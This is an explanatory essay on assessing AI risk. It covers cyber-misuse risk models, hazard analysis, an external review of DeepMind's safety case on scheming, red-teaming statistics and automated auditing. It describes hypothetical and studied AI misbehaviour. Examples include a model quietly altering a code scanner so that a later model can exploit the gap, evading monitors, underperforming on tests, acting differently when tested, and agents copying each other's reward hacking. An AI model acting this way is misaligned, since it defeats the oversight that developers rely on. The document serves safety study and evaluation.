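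Wisakanto and colleagues say that nobody can list every way AI could cause harm. They sample the possibilities instead and favor breadth over depth, preferring "a mediocre answer to the right question". The upper levels of their catalogue are meant to cover everything in outline, while the individual hazards at the bottom are examples that assessors have to supplement. The estimates are also coarse, given in bands such as orders of magnitude.

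### Nine cyber risk models

The research organisation SaferAI has tried to quantify the risk. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, modelled nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by leading states. Each model multiplies the number of attackers, their attempts per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage if it does, to give an expected yearly loss in dollars. The researchers estimated this loss both for a world in which AI gives attackers no real help and for one in which attackers have unrestricted use of AI of a given skill level.

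Nine human specialists, of the 43 the researchers approached, provided the estimates for ransomware attacks on small firms. Each had to make about 50 estimates, with ranges and reasons, and then revise them after a discussion. For the other scenarios, the researchers used a language model to simulate five experts, and one human specialist checked for implausible values.

With the AI of October 2025, the estimated risk was above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios. The researchers had chosen scenarios in which they expected AI to help attackers noticeably, so this is weak evidence about cyber attacks in general. The estimated risk fell below the baseline for state espionage and ransomware against large firms, where the simulated experts thought that current AI tools might hinder skilled attackers. Part of the fall may also be an artefact, because the simulated experts often gave narrower,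 more symmetrical ranges than the baseline had, which lowers the average when the baseline includes a few very large losses.

For the one scenario that both groups estimated, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6 per cent of the human ones on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70 per cent lower. If two factors are each 70 per cent lower, their product is about eleven times smaller, and the estimated increases in total risk differed by more than tenfold in places. The human specialists also varied in how well they judged their own uncertainty. When their answers were far from the group's, some gave wide ranges, while others stayed just as confident.

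Jackson and colleagues report that most current AI risk models ignore shared causes by treating their parameters as independent, although an AI that is good at one step of an attack is likely to be good at the others. If an attack has five steps, each with a 50 per cent chance of success, assuming independence gives about a 3 per cent chance that the whole attack succeeds, but the chance is 50 per cent if one underlying skill decides all five. Murray and colleagues reduce this error by asking for the chance of each step given that the previous one succeeded, and given the AI's benchmark score. They still advise against using their exact numbers for decisions, and published them so that experts could see precisely where they disagree.

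### Nothing marks the end of the list

The backward search in the seven-state system stopped when another round added no new states, which proved the map complete. A round of expert discussion that adds no new routes to harm doesn't prove the list complete, because the experts may simply have run out of ideas.

Jackson and colleagues, who drew on a workshop of 22 experts, found no objective criterion for deciding when a set of scenarios is sufficient. If the scenarios cover only part of the danger, the total risk calculated from them is a lower bound on the real risk. Coverage is incomplete even in cybersecurity, which has well-established catalogues of attack methods. Coverage is even harder to judge for a loss of control over AI, because there are no historical cases to check against.

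STPA seems to avoid the problem, but only for the controllers and instructions in the diagram. It asks four questions about each of a finite number of instructions, so the analysis must end. In *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026), which studies hazard analysis by language models, a fixed procedure creates a slot for every combination of controller, instruction and type of error. One resulting analysis has 15 hazards and 156 unsafe control actions, each linked to the rest. If the analyst left out a controller, however, the procedure has no slots for it. *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (2023) points out that the diagram varies with the analyst's perspective and significantly affects the outcome.

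A practical way to estimate how many hazards have been missed is to have two teams analyze the same system and compare their lists. Ecologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. If one team finds 20 hazards, the other finds 15, and 10 are on both lists, the estimated total is 20 × 15 / 10 = 30. The teams have found 25 between them, so about five are still missing. If only 3 are on both lists, the estimate is 100, and about two-thirds are still missing. The method assumes that the teams search independently and that every hazard is equally easy to find. Teams with the same training tend to find and overlook the same hazards, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low.

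The available comparisons don't measure this overlap directly. In *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, AI models from five vendors carried out standard STPA on the same three hardware systems, and their thoroughness differed more than threefold. When four of them repeated the work, the spread in the number of unsafe control actions was at most 12 per cent of the average in eleven of twelve cases. An analyst can therefore get a similar count each time and still have a much shorter list than another analyst. The counts don't show whether the longer lists included everything on the shorter ones.

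Human teams can also list threats that aren't real. In *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants* (2022), pairs of students looked for security threats using two versions of a standard checklist. On average, they listed 5.33 correct threats and 11.25 false ones with one version, and 5.90 correct and 9.50 false with the other. Roughly two out of three entries were wrong, though professionals might do better.

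Direct evidence on overlap between analysts comes from a neighbouring field. *AI-Driven Reproducibility and Analytical Robustness in Scientific Discovery* (2026) compares analysts who searched published studies for choices of method that could change the findings. Of the 55 affected findings, 41 were each identified by only one analyst. A medical expert examined ten cases with high scores for their possible consequences and judged nine to be minor or to rest on a less defensible method than the original. If hazard analysis is similar, a second team would add many entries, and someone would have to sort the serious ones from the rest.

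### What a partial map can rank

Defenders of these methods reply that engineers rarely need the complete list to decide what to do next. In the tank with the shared bug, halving the chance that the valve sticks would cut the risk of overflow by about a quarter. Replacing one cut-off with a different design without the bug would cut it by about 90 per cent. Replacing the cut-off remains the better measure whether the bug accounts for 3 or 30 per cent of cut-off failures. Jackson and colleagues make the same point about AI, where two risk models may disagree widely about the expected damage and still agree on which safeguard would help most.

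Building the risk model can be useful before anyone trusts its numbers. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) gives the example of a cyber attack in which one step, moving through a large codebase, rarely succeeds without AI. That step is a good place for a barrier, and the ability to complete it is worth testing for in new AI models.

The reply is sound for accidents. If ten equally likely routes lead to a harm and engineers block nine, the risk of an accident falls by 90 per cent. But an attacker can search for the tenth route and use it, just as they could use an action missing from a shield's model. Jackson and colleagues add that attackers and defenders keep adapting, so even a good ranking can soon be out of date.

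A regulator also cannot tell from a ranking whether the remaining risk is acceptable. That judgment requires an upper bound on the risk, and an incomplete list gives only a lower one. Touzet and colleagues surveyed five industries, including nuclear power and aviation, and found that all of them combine probabilistic estimates with firm guarantees against the outcomes they consider unacceptable. The researchers recommend the same combination for AI but acknowledge that such guarantees are hard to give for today's models, whose internal workings come from training and not from a design that engineers could check part by part.

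## Safety cases and what outside reviewers found

Unlike a list of hazards, a safety case commits its author to the conclusion that the system is safe enough for a stated use, and the author has to give reasons that other people can check.

### Claims, arguments, evidence and defeaters

A safety case begins with a top claim, such as "the tank will not overflow in the coming year". The author divides it into sub-claims, and divides those again until evidence can support each one. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* defines evidence as an artefact that establishes facts, such as a set of test results, and an argument as the rule that connects those facts to the claim. Engineers often draw the result as a tree, using notations such as those described in *Goal Structuring Notation and Claim Trees* on ASEMS Online, a British defence site.

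Authors can easily forget the argument that connects their evidence to their conclusion. Even if one of the tank's cut-offs worked in all 200 workshop tests, the author can't conclude that it will work in the basement without explaining why the workshop is enough like the basement.

A *defeater* is a reason to doubt either the claim itself or the step from the evidence to the claim. If the cut-off failed in the basement last March, the claim that it always works there is false. If the workshop tests used clean water and the basement tank holds muddy water that can jam the switch, the claim may still be true, but the tests no longer support it. The author has to answer each defeater with more evidence or a change to the system, or record the remaining doubt and justify accepting it.

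### Every hazard, or one sufficient condition

One way to organise the argument is by hazard. *Combining GSN and STPA for Safety Arguments* (Hirata and Nadjm-Tehrani) describes a safety case as an explanation of why engineers have eliminated or adequately mitigated all critical hazards. For the tank, separate branches would deal with a stuck valve, a faulty controller and the software bug in both cut-offs. The top claim then depends on the list of hazards being complete, which expert analysis cannot guarantee.

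Alternatively, the author can look for one condition that rules out the harm. Suppose the 100-litre tank starts empty and its only supply is a drum that holds 80 litres. The tank cannot overflow, whatever the valve, the controller and the cut-offs do, so the author needs only two measurements and doesn't have to list faults. As with an inductive invariant, the author can choose whichever condition is easiest to prove. But if someone refills the drum, the argument fails, and nobody has worked out what could happen next.

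According to Touzet and colleagues, safety cases and risk models differ mainly in that a safety case writer looks for the minimum evidence that makes a claim of safety credible, while a risk modeller tries to trace the routes from hazard to harm step by step. Even a perfectly robust safety case would not by itself explore every way a harm could happen. Searching for defeaters exposes some routes, but usually only those that threaten a claim already in the safety case.

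Authors also often replace a claim they cannot test with a related one they can. "The model cannot deceive its overseers" may become "the model failed these deception tests". A reader then learns about the tests but very little about how a real deception might happen. Touzet and colleagues therefore recommend using a risk model as an input to a safety case, to help support the claim that the developer has identified the main hazards.

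### Leveson's objection and Assurance 2.0

Nancy Leveson, the engineer who developed STPA, argued in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to notice the evidence for safety and overlook the rest. A convincing argument can then hide failures that nobody has examined. Leveson proposed that safety case writers try to show that the system is unsafe.

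Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, in *Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?* (2021), reject some criticisms of safety cases, such as the idea that developers write them only at the end of a project, but consider the risk of confirmation bias credible. Leveson has also suggested that regulators can adopt the mindset of the people presenting the evidence. In a 2014 mailing-list discussion, Peter Ladkin of the University of Bielefeld asked why, if so, the engineers authorised to approve civil aircraft designs don't suffer badly from the same bias. Civil aviation's safety record makes this a reasonable question. But aviation has detailed design standards and decades of accident data that can correct a biased reviewer, and advanced AI lacks these.

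Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby's method, Assurance 2.0, makes the search for contrary evidence part of writing the case. The author first checks that each step is valid and supported, then tries to break the argument with defeaters (reasons it might be wrong), and finally assesses the remaining doubts. The aim is "indefeasible" confidence, meaning no credible doubt is left that could change the conclusion. Reviewers can also write a *counter-case*, a structured argument that the original fails to justify its conclusion.

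This answers Leveson only if the people searching for defeaters want to find strong ones. A developer could fill a document with weak defeaters and defeat them all. Outsiders have less reason to do that, and in 2026 a group of them published a trial of the method on a real AI safety case.

### DeepMind's argument about scheming

In 2025, Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a safety case for using Gemini 2.5 Pro inside the company. It concerned *scheming*, in which a model covertly pursues aims that its developers did not intend. They argued that the model was unable to cause severe harm even if its aims were bad, and did not try to prove that its aims were good.

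Stephen Barrett, Robin Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, set out the reasoning. In outline:

1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model needs both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and at least basic *situational awareness*, which is knowledge of its own circumstances and the ability to use it.
2. The model lacks at least one of these abilities.
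3. Therefore it cannot cause severe harm.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true. The missing ability is a single sufficient condition, like the 80-litre drum, and would hold for every policy the model might follow.

For the first premise, DeepMind argued by analogy with employees that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging the company, so a model under similar oversight would need comparable skill. It cited expert consensus that the model would also need situational awareness. For the second premise, DeepMind relied on five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness. The model did badly on most of them.

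Because the second premise uses "or", it holds if DeepMind is right about either stealth or awareness. Suppose DeepMind has a 10 per cent chance of being wrong about each. If the errors are independent, the chance that it is wrong about both is only 1 per cent. But a shared cause could make both findings wrong, as with the tank's cut-offs, if the model hid its abilities throughout the tests. The first premise has no such backup. If it has a 20 per cent chance of being false, the argument has at least a 20 per cent chance of being unsound, however good the tests are.

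### Six reviewers and four person-months

The reviewers were six people who each worked about one day a week for three months, or about four person-months. Their expertise covered system safety, AI governance, machine learning and AI testing, though some had never worked on a safety case. DeepMind clarified the intended top claim before the review started and had a chance to comment on a draft near the end. Otherwise the reviewers worked from published documents.

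Each reviewer first read the safety case alone and wrote down doubts, so the group would not settle on one view too early. The team then examined the case's scope and logic, built its own model of the deployed system, traced possible routes to harm, weighed the evidence and wrote three counter-cases. Following Leveson's advice, they tried to show that the system was not safe to deploy.

The outside reviewers could not tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case in its decision to deploy Gemini 2.5 or had published it as exploratory research. They applied the standard for a deployment decision, which may be stricter than DeepMind intended. They also praised the case as unusually explicit about its argument and some of its weaknesses, and commended DeepMind for releasing its tests.

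The review is stronger evidence of the faults it identified than of the value of Assurance 2.0, because Bloomfield is one of the method's inventors and no second team reviewed the same case without it. The reviewers also report that many of the problems they later developed had already come up as doubts on the first reading. Members with more experience of AI and safety assurance found more of them.

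### Routes outside the argument

DeepMind had described three threats, in which a model sabotages code, research or decisions. The reviewers found no formal hazard analysis behind them, so they developed four pathways of their own:

| Pathway | Must the model be misaligned? | Are stealth and situational awareness necessary? | Reviewers' view of plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model weakens safety tools during routine work, and a later model exploits the gaps | Yes | Awareness probably, stealth generally not | Low to moderate, but rising |
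| Staff rely on AI until they no longer understand their systems well enough to intervene | No | No | High without robust oversight |
| A model combines harmless-looking steps into an attack | Yes | Both to some degree, but less than DeepMind assumed | Low to medium-high, depending on the harm |
| An employee gives a model too much access or approves its work too readily | No | Helpful but not necessary | Moderate |

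In one version of the first pathway, a model helps maintain a program that scans code for security flaws. It changes a search pattern so that the scanner skips certain files. The small change passes review, and nothing goes wrong until a more capable model exploits the gap months later. The reviewers think this would take little stealth because AI produces more code than people could closely check.

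The third pathway depends on what surrounds the model. The model can learn from instructions, stored notes and earlier conversations where it is running and what its overseers can see, so it has less to work out. The reviewers' diagram of a deployed system has eleven components, including the language model, memory, tools and monitors, but DeepMind's tests mainly examined the language model.

The second and fourth pathways don't require scheming, so DeepMind could fairly say they lie outside an argument about scheming. The first and third challenge that argument directly, but they are scenarios from a group exercise, not demonstrated attacks, and the plausibility ratings are the team's own judgement.

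### CrowdStrike and Knight Capital

The reviewers also looked for past cases of severe harm that had not required exceptional stealth. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty configuration update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. The reviewers cite an estimate that this cost the British economy alone up to £2.3 billion. On 1 August 2012, the American trading firm Knight Capital released faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and cost the firm more than $460 million.

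DeepMind had given no threshold for severe harm, so the reviewers defined it as losses above $1 billion, at least 100 deaths or thousands of casualties in a single incident. Only the CrowdStrike incident meets this definition, while the Knight Capital incident falls short.

One step in DeepMind's argument is that humans under default oversight "cannot cause severe harm". The CrowdStrike example disproves this as a general statement. DeepMind could reply that the claim covers only its own oversight, which is stricter than CrowdStrike's, but it would then have to describe that oversight in detail, which it had not done.

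The top claim in DeepMind's diagram is also broad. It is that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned", with no mention of scheming. The reviewers understood that DeepMind chose this wording deliberately, assuming that oversight would prevent severe harm whether or not the model was scheming. An accident is therefore a fair test of the claim. If one faulty update can get past a company's checks and cause this much damage, a mistake by an AI model might too. The example does not prove that Gemini could have caused such harm at Google, but it seriously weakens the reason for thinking it could not.

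The narrower claim, that a misaligned model needs top human-level stealth to cause severe harm on purpose, still holds in a weaker form. Nobody at CrowdStrike was trying to cause a crash or hide one, so the accident shows that one approved change could cause severe harm, but not how hard it would be for a saboteur to find such a change in advance. Finding one might take great technical skill. Getting it approved might take less stealth than DeepMind assumed, because a deliberate fault that looked like an honest mistake would face the same checks as an actual mistake.

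A case in which a person deliberately evaded oversight would be a better test. The reviewers briefly mention one at the French bank Société Générale, where a trader's concealed bets led to losses of €4.9 billion in 2008. The case partly supports both sides, because ordinary oversight failed but the trader had to work hard to evade it. DeepMind did not define "top human-level" stealth, so it is unclear whether the trader's concealment qualifies.

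### The verdicts on the evidence

To weigh a test result, the reviewers asked how much more likely it would be if the claim were true than if it were false. They gave their answers in words, because any exact figures would have been highly subjective:

| Ability | Evidence that the model lacked it on DeepMind's tests | Evidence that the model would lack it in real use |
|---|---|---|
| Top human-level stealth | Moderate | Weak |
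| Basic situational awareness | Moderate | Weak |

Nine of the eleven awareness tests required the same insight, that the model had to change a configuration file to complete its task, so the reviewers counted the eleven as about three distinct tests. If each independent failure doubled the odds that the model lacked awareness, eleven failures would multiply those odds by 2,048, but three would multiply them by only 8.

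The reviewers gave real weight to two of the five stealth tests. In one, the model had to cover its tracks, and in the other it had to word forbidden content so that a monitor would miss it. The reviewers judged two others to be weak evidence against DeepMind's claim. The fifth tested planning as much as stealth.

The reviewers were also unconvinced by DeepMind's appeal to expert consensus. The sources showed that situational awareness comes in degrees and matters for safety, but not that "basic" awareness is the minimum needed for severe harm. One of the two papers DeepMind cited for this point also discussed alignment failures that require no situational awareness.

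The first counter-case combines these points with a more general objection to behavioural testing. Engineers of the most critical systems often have to show that the probability of failure is around one in a billion. To show this with 95 per cent confidence by testing alone, they would need about three billion independent trials without a failure. The reviewers argue that when nobody understands how a system works, behavioural tests alone cannot support a decision this important.

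The second counter-case concerns human oversight. DeepMind did not specify who reviews the model's work, how quickly they can intervene or who can shut it down. A model can produce more work than people can examine, and copies of one model may all make the same mistake. In the third counter-case, the reviewers argue that tests of a product are not enough without assurance about the organisation behind it. For example, a test of one version reveals little about the next unless someone controls and records the changes. In every counter-case, the reviewers argue only that DeepMind had not justified its claim that Gemini couldn't cause severe harm, not that it would.

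### What DeepMind had already conceded

The reviewers list 20 defeaters and mark ten of them as already noted in DeepMind's own paper. DeepMind had acknowledged that a model might act faster than its overseers, have more opportunities to do harm than an employee, or write code too advanced for people to understand. It had also warned that companies might save money by supervising AI less closely than staff, that the results of DeepMind's tests might not carry over to real sabotage, and that a model might have underperformed on those tests.

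The reviewers object that DeepMind listed these ten without estimating the risk they left or explaining why that risk was acceptable. Their more original objections concern the wording of the top claim, the possibility that one of the two abilities is enough for severe harm, and the help a model gets from its surroundings. If one ability can be enough, DeepMind would have to show that the model lacks both, and the second premise would no longer provide a backup.

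DeepMind expected its conclusion to hold for about four months and to cover the model's immediate successors. The reviewers objected that the company would spend those months improving abilities such as planning, which make a model more useful but can also make it stealthier. They wanted measurable signs that would show when the safety case had expired.

### What older engineering standards would add

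In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan find similar gaps across the AI safety cases they examined. In older industries, engineers begin a safety case early in development and maintain it until they retire the system. Aircraft engine makers, for example, test whether an engine survives a bird strike, but they also rely on years of design decisions that reduce the chance of harm. In many AI safety cases, the only argument is that a finished model is safe to deploy because tests found no dangerous behaviour.

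By those standards, a developer would keep a *hazard log* of the hazards it identified and what staff have done about each one. It would try to remove each hazard, reduce the risk from those it could not remove, and name someone responsible for accepting the remaining risk. Feakins, Habli and Morgan warn that without this work, a safety case can become "paper safety", a document that merely approves a decision already made. Accident investigators used the same phrase after the loss of a British Nimrod aircraft in 2006, according to the MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk Management in the Oil and Gas Industry*.

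Any AI developer can keep a hazard log, but filling it in early is much harder because many of a model's abilities become apparent only after training.

British practice also requires engineers to reduce risk until the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Feakins, Habli and Morgan suggest that this rule could help with existential risks, whose severity might otherwise count as infinite. But if the severity were infinite, no cost would be disproportionate, so the developer would still need a finite estimate of the harm to apply the rule.

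The top goal in their example of a better argument is that an AI system "does not lead to catastrophic impact". The example addresses two hazards, help with weapons of mass destruction and deceptive behaviour by the model, and includes controls during development, at deployment and afterwards. It is only an illustration and does not list every hazard.

### An argument that covers more routes

In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), a largely different team, tried to combine the two kinds of argument. They imagined a company, RobotCorp, that makes robots for workplaces shared with people and wants a Gemini 2.5 agent to write some of the robots' software.

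DeepMind's safety case was of little use to RobotCorp. It assumed oversight inside Google, which a customer does not get with the model. Barrett and colleagues conclude that the case was a control argument, one that depends on safeguards around the model, although DeepMind had presented it as an argument from inability. The earlier reviewers had raised this doubt on first reading but did not pursue it. DeepMind's threshold of "severe harm", which it did not define, was also far too high for a robot maker like RobotCorp, whose limit was a loss of $10 million or any death.

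The new top claim is that the chance of unacceptable harm from three months' use of the agent is below 1 in 10,000. The team divided this allowance among the possible causes:

| Cause of harm | Maximum probability | Where the argument belongs |
|---|---|---|
| Human malice | 1 in 20,000 | A separate safety case |
| Mistakes by the agent | 1 in 40,000 | A separate safety case |
| Scheming by the agent | 1 in 40,000 | This safety case |

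Scheming then has two branches, one for harm through the robots' code and one for harm through the company's own systems. For the robots' code, the draft includes physical limits that software cannot override, such as a cap on a robot's output. These work whether a fault comes from scheming or from an honest mistake, so the argument no longer depends on the agent lacking stealth. The draft also requires independent tools to check the code and two people to review any change that affects safety, at first without seeing the agent's explanation of its work.

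Barrett and colleagues say that splitting the argument by pathway and adding these controls fixes the gap in DeepMind's case. The structure is better, but they still have to gather most of the evidence. They note that the review layers might share a weakness, and they plan to remove the old inability argument, which the draft keeps as extra support. The arithmetic is also unfinished, because the draft allots the entire 1 in 40,000 allowed for scheming to the robots' code and leaves nothing for the company's other systems.

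For these reasons, the team changed the draft's purpose to informing a decision about whether to fund more work on the controls and the evidence, rather than supporting deployment. Even for that purpose, its list of pathways had gaps. When the team compared it with British guidance on insider threats, they found they had not considered how the agent might influence employees or help an outsider get into the company's systems.

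## Red-teaming: what a search for failures can show

Reviewers of a safety case look for faults in its argument, while red-teamers run the system and try to make it fail. Both can miss something, but engineers have worked out fairly exactly how much passing every test in a set can prove.

### One failure, or none

A single failure disproves the claim that a system never fails, but finding none is harder to interpret. The seven-state system with the recovery rule and 1 per cent slips ends in disaster about once in 5,000 runs, so a tester who ran it 1,000 times would have an 82 per cent chance of seeing no disasters.

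Testing proves much more if the tester knows what it has covered. A tester who could try both actions in each of the five states that offer a choice could reconstruct the whole table in only ten trials, then work out every route to X.

Few real systems allow this. Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2024), in *Rigorous Simulation-based Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems*, point out that testing, unlike verification, can only detect violations. Testers therefore usually rely on a *coverage function*, a number from 0 to 1 that measures how much of a system's behaviour the tests have explored. For ordinary software, it may be the share of lines of code that the tests have run. Even full coverage of this kind can miss failures, since a line that divides by a number can work in every test and still fail when the number is zero. Full coverage is hard to define for a language model, because the possible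 inputs include any text that someone could write.

A public red-teaming contest in November 2026 shows how little one search that finds no failures may prove. According to *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a website run by the AI security company Gray Swan, 4,508 participants made 5.7 million attempts and 157,308 of them succeeded, but about three-quarters of the participants had no success. Some of those people may hardly have tried, but a developer who had hired one of them and received a clean report would still have learned very little.

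### The arithmetic of a clean record

Suppose a system fails independently on each trial with the same probability *p*. The chance that *n* trials all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper limit on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5 per cent. For small *p*, (1 − p)ⁿ is close to e⁻ⁿᵖ, which equals 0.05 when np is about 3. After *n* trials without a failure, the limit is therefore about 3/n.

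| Clean trials | 95% upper limit on the failure rate | Failures a day at that limit, in a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% (one in a million) | 1 |

The upper limit is the highest failure rate that remains reasonably plausible after the tests, not an estimate of the actual rate, which could be zero. One failure in 3,000 trials would disprove the claim that the system never fails, but would raise the limit only from 0.1 to about 0.16 per cent.

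Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, calculate what someone with no prior opinion about a program should expect after it has run without failure for a time t₀. The chance that it survives a further time *t* is t₀/(t₀ + t), so it has an even chance of failing before it has run for another t₀. The same formula applies to uses instead of hours. After 3,000 uses without a failure, the program has about a 0.3 per cent chance of getting through the next million without one.

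Strong prior knowledge can improve these odds. Suppose a program needs an even chance of running for a million hours without failure, and testers can watch it for only a thousand. Littlewood and Strigini show that the testers would essentially have to believe the program met that requirement before they started. They concluded that experience with similar products, good development methods and formal proof, even in combination, were not enough to justify that belief for complex software.

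### A million years of testing

Some critical aircraft systems must fail less than once in a billion hours of operation. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) calculates how long engineers would have to test a similarly reliable system to see it fail once. If the probability of failure on a ten-hour flight is one in a billion, the average wait is about 10¹⁰ hours, or 1.1 million years. With ten copies running at once, it is 114,000 years, and with 10,000 copies it is still 114 years.

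Fixing bugs during testing does not shorten the testing time enough. Butler and Finelli fitted a curve to one experimental program's failure rate, which fell as programmers removed bugs. If the trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the same reliability, and finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years. The bugs that cause failures most often tend to appear first, so each later bug takes longer to find, and fixing it improves the program less. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in every 5,000 years of running.

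Computers have since become much faster, and engineers can run many simulated tests in parallel. Three million trials is feasible for many AI systems, as the 5.7 million attempts in Gray Swan's twelve-day contest suggest. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accept that faster simulation has extended what testing can show, but they argue that other doubts then matter more, such as whether the test equipment is trustworthy and whether the *oracle*, the person or program that decides if each test passed, makes mistakes. If an oracle detects only half of all failures, 3,000 apparently clean trials put the upper limit on the failure rate at 0.2 per cent instead of 0.1.

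### When tests differ from use

The 3/n rule also requires independent trials that match the system's real use. Neither condition is easy to meet.

Suppose a tester runs 30 situations a hundred times each and sees no failures. If the system always behaves the same way in a given situation, these 3,000 trials contain only 30 independent results. The upper limit on the share of new situations in which it would fail is then about 10 per cent, a hundred times higher than the rule would give for 3,000 independent trials.

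A mismatch between the tests and real use can be a bigger problem, and more tests of the same kind don't fix it. If 1 per cent of real requests belong to a type missing from the tests, and the system fails on half of them, it will fail 5,000 times in a million uses a day, however many tests it has passed. An attacker can send only requests of that type. A model may also behave better when it recognises that it is being tested.

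A failure in use can also cause further failures. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents on *reward hacking*, which means cheating on a task to pass an automated check. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate do it. When the shared record showed that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94 per cent of the agents who saw it cheated too. In networks of 256 agents, 44 per cent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest. Testing agents one at a time could therefore greatly underestimate how often they cheat when a company runs them in teams with a shared record of work.

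### Forecasting failures that have not happened yet

Counting failures discards useful information, because a test that nearly failed counts the same as one that was never close. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues, a group mostly from the AI company Anthropic, rely on those near misses to predict failures in a much larger number of uses.

A language model can answer the same query differently each time. Its *elicitation probability* for a query is the chance that the answer shows the unwanted behaviour. A query that looks safe in a test can still have an elicitation probability of one in a million. Researchers can calculate the probability of a specific answer from the model's output probabilities, so they don't need to sample a million answers.

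The method converts each elicitation probability *p* into a score, ψ = −log(−log p). It then fits a straight line to the ten highest scores in the test, relating each score to the logarithm of the share of queries that score higher. Extending the line predicts the score of the worst query in a larger sample.

For example, suppose the worst query in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶, and the worst in 1,000 has one of 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third. On a straight line, it shrinks by another third with each further tenfold increase in queries:

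| Number of queries | Elicitation probability of the worst one |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 1.7% |

Jones and colleagues tested such forecasts on Anthropic's models by comparing them with what happened in samples of up to 90,000 queries. For requests that sought dangerous information, the forecast for the worst query was within a factor of ten of the truth 72 per cent of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so the other 28 per cent of forecasts must have been wrong by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average, a factor of about 3,000. Many of the probabilities were so small that even an error this large made little practical difference, but a developer would not know in advance whether its own error mattered.

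The forecasts were too low, and so falsely reassuring, 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. When predicting how often queries would exceed a chosen danger level that no test query had exceeded, the forecasting method was wrong by a factor of six to seven on average, while the simpler method was wrong by a factor of at least 2,000.

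The risk can also be high without any particularly bad query. If each of 100,000 queries has a one in 100,000 chance of producing the behaviour, the chance that at least one does is 63 per cent.

These forecasts loosen the 3/n limit by assuming that the line stays straight beyond the data. The experiments support this assumption for samples up to about a thousand times larger than the test, but a popular model may receive billions of queries. Jones and colleagues also drew the test queries and the later ones from the same source, and they did not study people who change their queries in response to the model's answers.

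### Searching for the likeliest failure

Engineers developed *adaptive stress testing* to find rare failures in aircraft collision-avoidance systems. A simulator normally leaves random events, such as sensor errors and gusts of wind, to chance, but in this method a search algorithm chooses them. The algorithm scores well when a run ends in failure, and it loses points for each improbable event it used. If the run ends safely, the algorithm also loses points according to how far the system stayed from failure. Over many runs, it learns to produce increasingly likely failures.

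In the seven-state system with the recovery rule, a red-team search would select when the system slips. The most likely route to disaster is S, B, D, X, which needs two slips and has a probability of one in 10,000. The route through A and C is almost as likely, so random testing would take 5,000 runs on average to produce a disaster. A search that favours slips could find one in a few attempts.

The probability of the route to failure that the search finds is a lower limit on the risk. In this case, it is half the total risk of one in 5,000. The search gives no upper limit, because it may miss a more likely route and can use only the random events in the simulator.

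Li and colleagues work out the hardest driving situations in advance. In each one, the car has to switch from approaching a junction or merging lane cautiously to driving across or into it. They calculate starting positions and speeds from which a safe manoeuvre is only just possible, so every test begins inside the safe region and any crash is the autopilot's fault. They assume an autopilot that passes the hardest case will also pass milder ones. In tests of four open-source autopilots, they found accidents, software failures and traffic violations that random simulation would probably have missed, because they occur only at very specific positions and speeds.

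Testing comes nearest to mapping when one successful test covers a whole range of situations. This depends on the system behaving in an orderly way. A car that can stop for an obstacle 30 metres away should be able to stop for one at 40 metres, and the laws of motion support that inference for the brakes but not for the software. Littlewood and Strigini note that a small change in a program's input can completely change its output, and that failures usually come from unusual combinations of events rather than from too much of any one kind of stress. A learned autopilot might stop at 30 metres and drive on at 40 because the camera image looks different.

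### AI systems that look for failures

Developers now use AI for much of their red-teaming. In automated auditing, one AI agent invents situations and simulates the user or the environment, while another reads the transcript and flags anything suspicious. This allows far more tests than people could run, but the results depend on an AI's judgment of what counts as a failure.

The UK's AI Security Institute has used the second half of this arrangement in its cybersecurity tests. An AI monitor read each model's reasoning and actions and flagged attempts to cheat, defined as going outside the permitted scope or breaking an explicit rule. The institute tested the monitor on cheating that people had already found, to estimate how much it missed, and treats the measured rates of cheating as lower limits. People may find it hardest to spot the same subtle cases that the monitor misses, so this check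 could underestimate the number of missed cases.

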